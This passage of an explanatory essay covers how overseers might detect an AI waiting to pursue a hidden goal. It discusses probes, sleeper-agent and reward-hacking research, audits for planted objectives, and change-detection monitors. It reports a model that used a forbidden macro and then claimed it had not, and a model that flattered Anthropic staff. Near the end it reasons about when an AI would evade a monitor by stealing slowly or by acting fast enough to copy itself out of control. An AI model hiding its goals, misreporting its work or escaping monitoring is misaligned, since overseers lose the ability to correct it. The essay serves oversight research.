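She might learn more by comparing two agents with the same goal but different patience. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, behaviour under two discount rates can determine the reward. In the reinvestment model, an agent with ten years or less to run spends from the first day, so a copy with a short horizon would show the goal that the patient agent is hiding. But the developers would have to convince the copy that its horizon was short, and even then it would hide its goal if it cared about what the patient agent could achieve later.

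### The valuation moves first

An agent's behaviour can stay the same for years while its reasons for waiting weaken. In the investment example with a threshold of twice the cost, the opportunity is worth x²/(4I) when the project is worth x and costs I. Building now brings x − I. The advantage of waiting is the difference:

x²/(4I) − (x − I) = (x − 2I)²/(4I).

With a cost of $1 million, a volatility of 20 per cent and no expected growth in the project's worth, this gives:

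| Project's worth | What the investor does | Advantage of waiting | Chance that she builds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Waits | $250,000 | 0.04% |
| $1.25 million | Waits | $140,600 | 1.5% |
| $1.5 million | Waits | $62,500 | 13% |
| $1.75 million | Waits | $15,600 | 47% |
| $1.9 million | Waits | $2,500 | 78% |
| $2 million | Builds | 0 | 100% |

Her actions don't change until the last row, but someone who could read the third column would be able to predict the switch before then.

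The observer's estimate of the project's worth is least precise near the threshold, where it matters most, because the gap flattens as it approaches zero. Suppose her reading of the gap may be wrong by $10,000 either way. If she reads $62,500, she can place the project's worth between about $1.46 million and $1.54 million, but if she reads zero, it could be anywhere from $1.8 million to the threshold. She would do better to raise the alarm early and accept some false alarms. An alarm at $1.5 million would be false one time in four, because that share of investors never reaches the threshold.

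In the hundred-year reinvestment problem, the shadow price falls by about 10 per cent a year until it reaches 1, when the agent switches. An observer who knew the return on capital and the shadow price on the first day could work out the date of the switch 90 years in advance.

This kind of warning depends on the state variable moving smoothly. In the dice model of Axelrod and Iliev, an agent facing stakes of 1 gains about 1.08 by waiting, but the next roll may be a six regardless of this one. An AI waiting for a war or a serious cyberattack might likewise go from a wide gap to none overnight. A closing gap also doesn't indicate what the AI's goal is, because an honest AI about to hand in a finished piece of work has one too.

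It isn't clear that anyone could read such a gap in a language model, but some evidence suggests that models carry related quantities. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons", a small set of neurons that encode how much reward a model expects from its current position. The researchers found them with a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They fitted the probe using rewards they already knew, which an overseer who doesn't know an AI's goal can't do. She would also need two numbers, the value of waiting and the value of acting, and an expected reward is only one. An AI also might not compute the gap at all, and might instead respond to some simple cue, as a bumblebee colony may respond to the amount of brood in the nest.

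### Reading a model's internals

The early success with probes came from models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. In 2024 Anthropic reported on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They took the difference between the two sets of activations and measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in that direction. Before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour above a safe one 99.3 per cent of the time.

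But this probe detects a trigger that has already arrived. It correctly gave low scores to coding prompts dated 2023, since the model answered them normally. A company that tested the model only on such prompts would have seen good behaviour and low probe scores. In the investor's terms, the probe can distinguish $2 million from lower values, but it hasn't been shown to distinguish $1.9 million from $1 million.

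Probes can also raise more false alarms than real ones when deception is rare. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. The probes ranked a deceptive response above an honest one between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose a probe this good flags 95 per cent of deceptive responses and 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, only about one in a hundred flagged responses will be deceptive.

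Some results from 2026 come closer to detecting a switch before it happens. They concern *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked an internal score as models trained. On average, the score passed 0.35 near training step 124, and the rate of hacking reached a sustained 25 per cent near step 164. Among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that still hacked little, those with higher scores went on to hack more and sooner. The researchers call the 0.35 level descriptive, so the 40-step lead hasn't been tested as a warning, though the score also rises before hacking does when the threshold is set at nearby levels.

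The warning can also come within a single task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations often revealed hacking while the text still looked harmless or ambiguous. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies an internal state of things "going badly" before the hack. The researchers located this state without examples of hacking, then altered the activations directly to test whether it was a cause of the hacking.

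An observer of a waiting AI would want to find changes like these, in valuation or mood, that precede a change in behaviour. But the comparison is loose. The model in the training study was changing, whereas the AI in the argument keeps the same goal and policy throughout. Also, a model that cheats because its task is going badly isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

### Looking for the goal itself

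An overseer who can't tell when the switch will come may still be able to find the goal. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

The model's objective was to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of such systems, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could easily notice that the model added chocolate to recipes without working out why.

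Earlier successes on this model depended on access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method that doesn't need that access in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. An AI auditor using this method could prompt the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that connected the chocolate with known biases in scoring systems.

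Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who had the tool but not the training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without the tool. At 12 per cent, twenty independent audits would have a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But the overseer would have two or three correct reports and seventeen or eighteen that missed it, and would have to work out which were correct.

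The same tool can help show whether a good test record deserves trust. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions suggested in 26 per cent of cases that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with under 1 per cent in ordinary use. A model would have to suspect tests to save its bad behaviour for real use, though it could also suspect them without planning to behave differently elsewhere. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and added a line to its code claiming it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

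Descriptions can be wrong, however. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading. An auditor can check those details against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirm them by other methods. The descriptions also depend on which stage of the model's processing the activations come from. When they read activations from a later stage, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

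On a wider range of models, reading a model's internals has helped less than prompting it well. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI auditor investigate each one, with ten guesses per attempt. The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58 per cent of the time using the best tool, which gave the model many varied openings to continue as plain text. No tool that read or altered activations did as well.

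One of the hidden behaviours resembles a switch. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Tools that read activations didn't help the auditor find this, but when the auditor made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then made the same claim and saw the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor might therefore be able to discover a hidden condition for misbehaving before it arises in use, at least if training has taught the model what the condition looks like.

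### Planted goals and natural ones

All these audits looked for something researchers had planted, which may make them too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after narrow training of this kind. In 33 models, the difference in activations revealed what the training had been about, even on unrelated text. The researchers call such traces "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data and aims. A goal that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse, and there might be no earlier version of the model that differed only in lacking that goal.

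Anthropic raised a similar doubt about its sleeper agents. In some layers, whether the model would misbehave was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions, and the best of 1,000 random directions made a fairly good probe. The strength of this signal may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the behaviour.

How a model learned to hide its behaviour also affects how easily auditors can detect it. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools was 51 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors using only conversation did much better on models that more often put their planted bias into words (correlation 0.79). An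 AI that was careful to conceal its goal would presumably seldom put it into words, so these auditors would do badly on it.

On the other hand, an AI that decides for itself when to act has to keep track of its chances of success, its overseers and its goal, whereas a sleeper agent can simply react to a date. That much thinking might be hard to hide from someone reading the AI's activations. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers can check a reading of a hidden objective only when they planted the objective themselves, which they haven't done in a model in ordinary use.

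### How quickly an observer notices

Once the AI's behaviour changes, an observer can detect the switch without reading its activations. She wants to notice quickly without raising too many false alarms, a problem that statisticians call *quickest change detection*. Gary Lorden published the central result in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes his contribution. If false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is about

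ln(average time between false alarms) / (information per observation).

A procedure called CUSUM comes close to this limit. After each observation, the observer adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between changed and normal behaviour to a running total. She resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches the logarithm in the formula. Normal behaviour keeps lowering the total, while changed behaviour raises it by the information per observation.

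With 10,000 steps between false alarms, the logarithm is 9.2. The delay is then about 5 steps if each step after the change supplies 2 nats, and about 184 steps if each supplies 0.05. For the AI whose requests for permissions rise from 10 to 11 per cent of tasks, the delay is about 17,000 steps. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds 4.6 to the logarithm, which lengthens each of these delays by only about half.

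Lorden's measure of delay suits an intelligent opponent because it takes the worst case over every possible date of the change and everything the observer might have seen beforehand. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this is the delay she would face if an adversary could see her data and choose the worst moment to change. An AI with access to its own monitoring logs would be in that position. CUSUM limits what the AI could gain, because the running total never falls below zero, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't give it extra time before detection. But the formula assumes that the observer knows what the changed behaviour will look like, and she may not if she doesn't know the AI's goal.

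A sudden change is noticed sooner than a gradual one, but it may also do its damage sooner. Suppose an AI diverts the same amount of money at each step, and its accounts normally vary by about one unit from step to step. If it takes 2 units a step, each step gives 2 nats of evidence, and the AI takes about 9 units before the alarm. If it takes 0.32 units a step, each step gives 0.05 nats, and it takes about 58 units before the alarm. An AI that wants money would do better to steal slowly. An AI that needs only three steps to copy itself beyond its developers' control would do better to act suddenly, because an alarm after five steps would come too late.

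Real detectors can take far longer than the formula's minimum delay. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the formula to the moment when a language model starts making things up, and estimated a minimum delay of 1.3 *tokens* (words or parts of words) with one false alarm per hundred tokens. The best detectors in the paper took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so many ended before the alarm.

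Developers can give themselves more time by delaying the AI's most consequential actions. If a large transfer or a change to security settings takes effect only after 20 steps, an alarm after 5 steps leaves 15 steps to cancel it. But if their detector were as far from the minimum as Itkin's was on the cases it caught, the alarm would come after about 40 steps, and they would need a longer delay.
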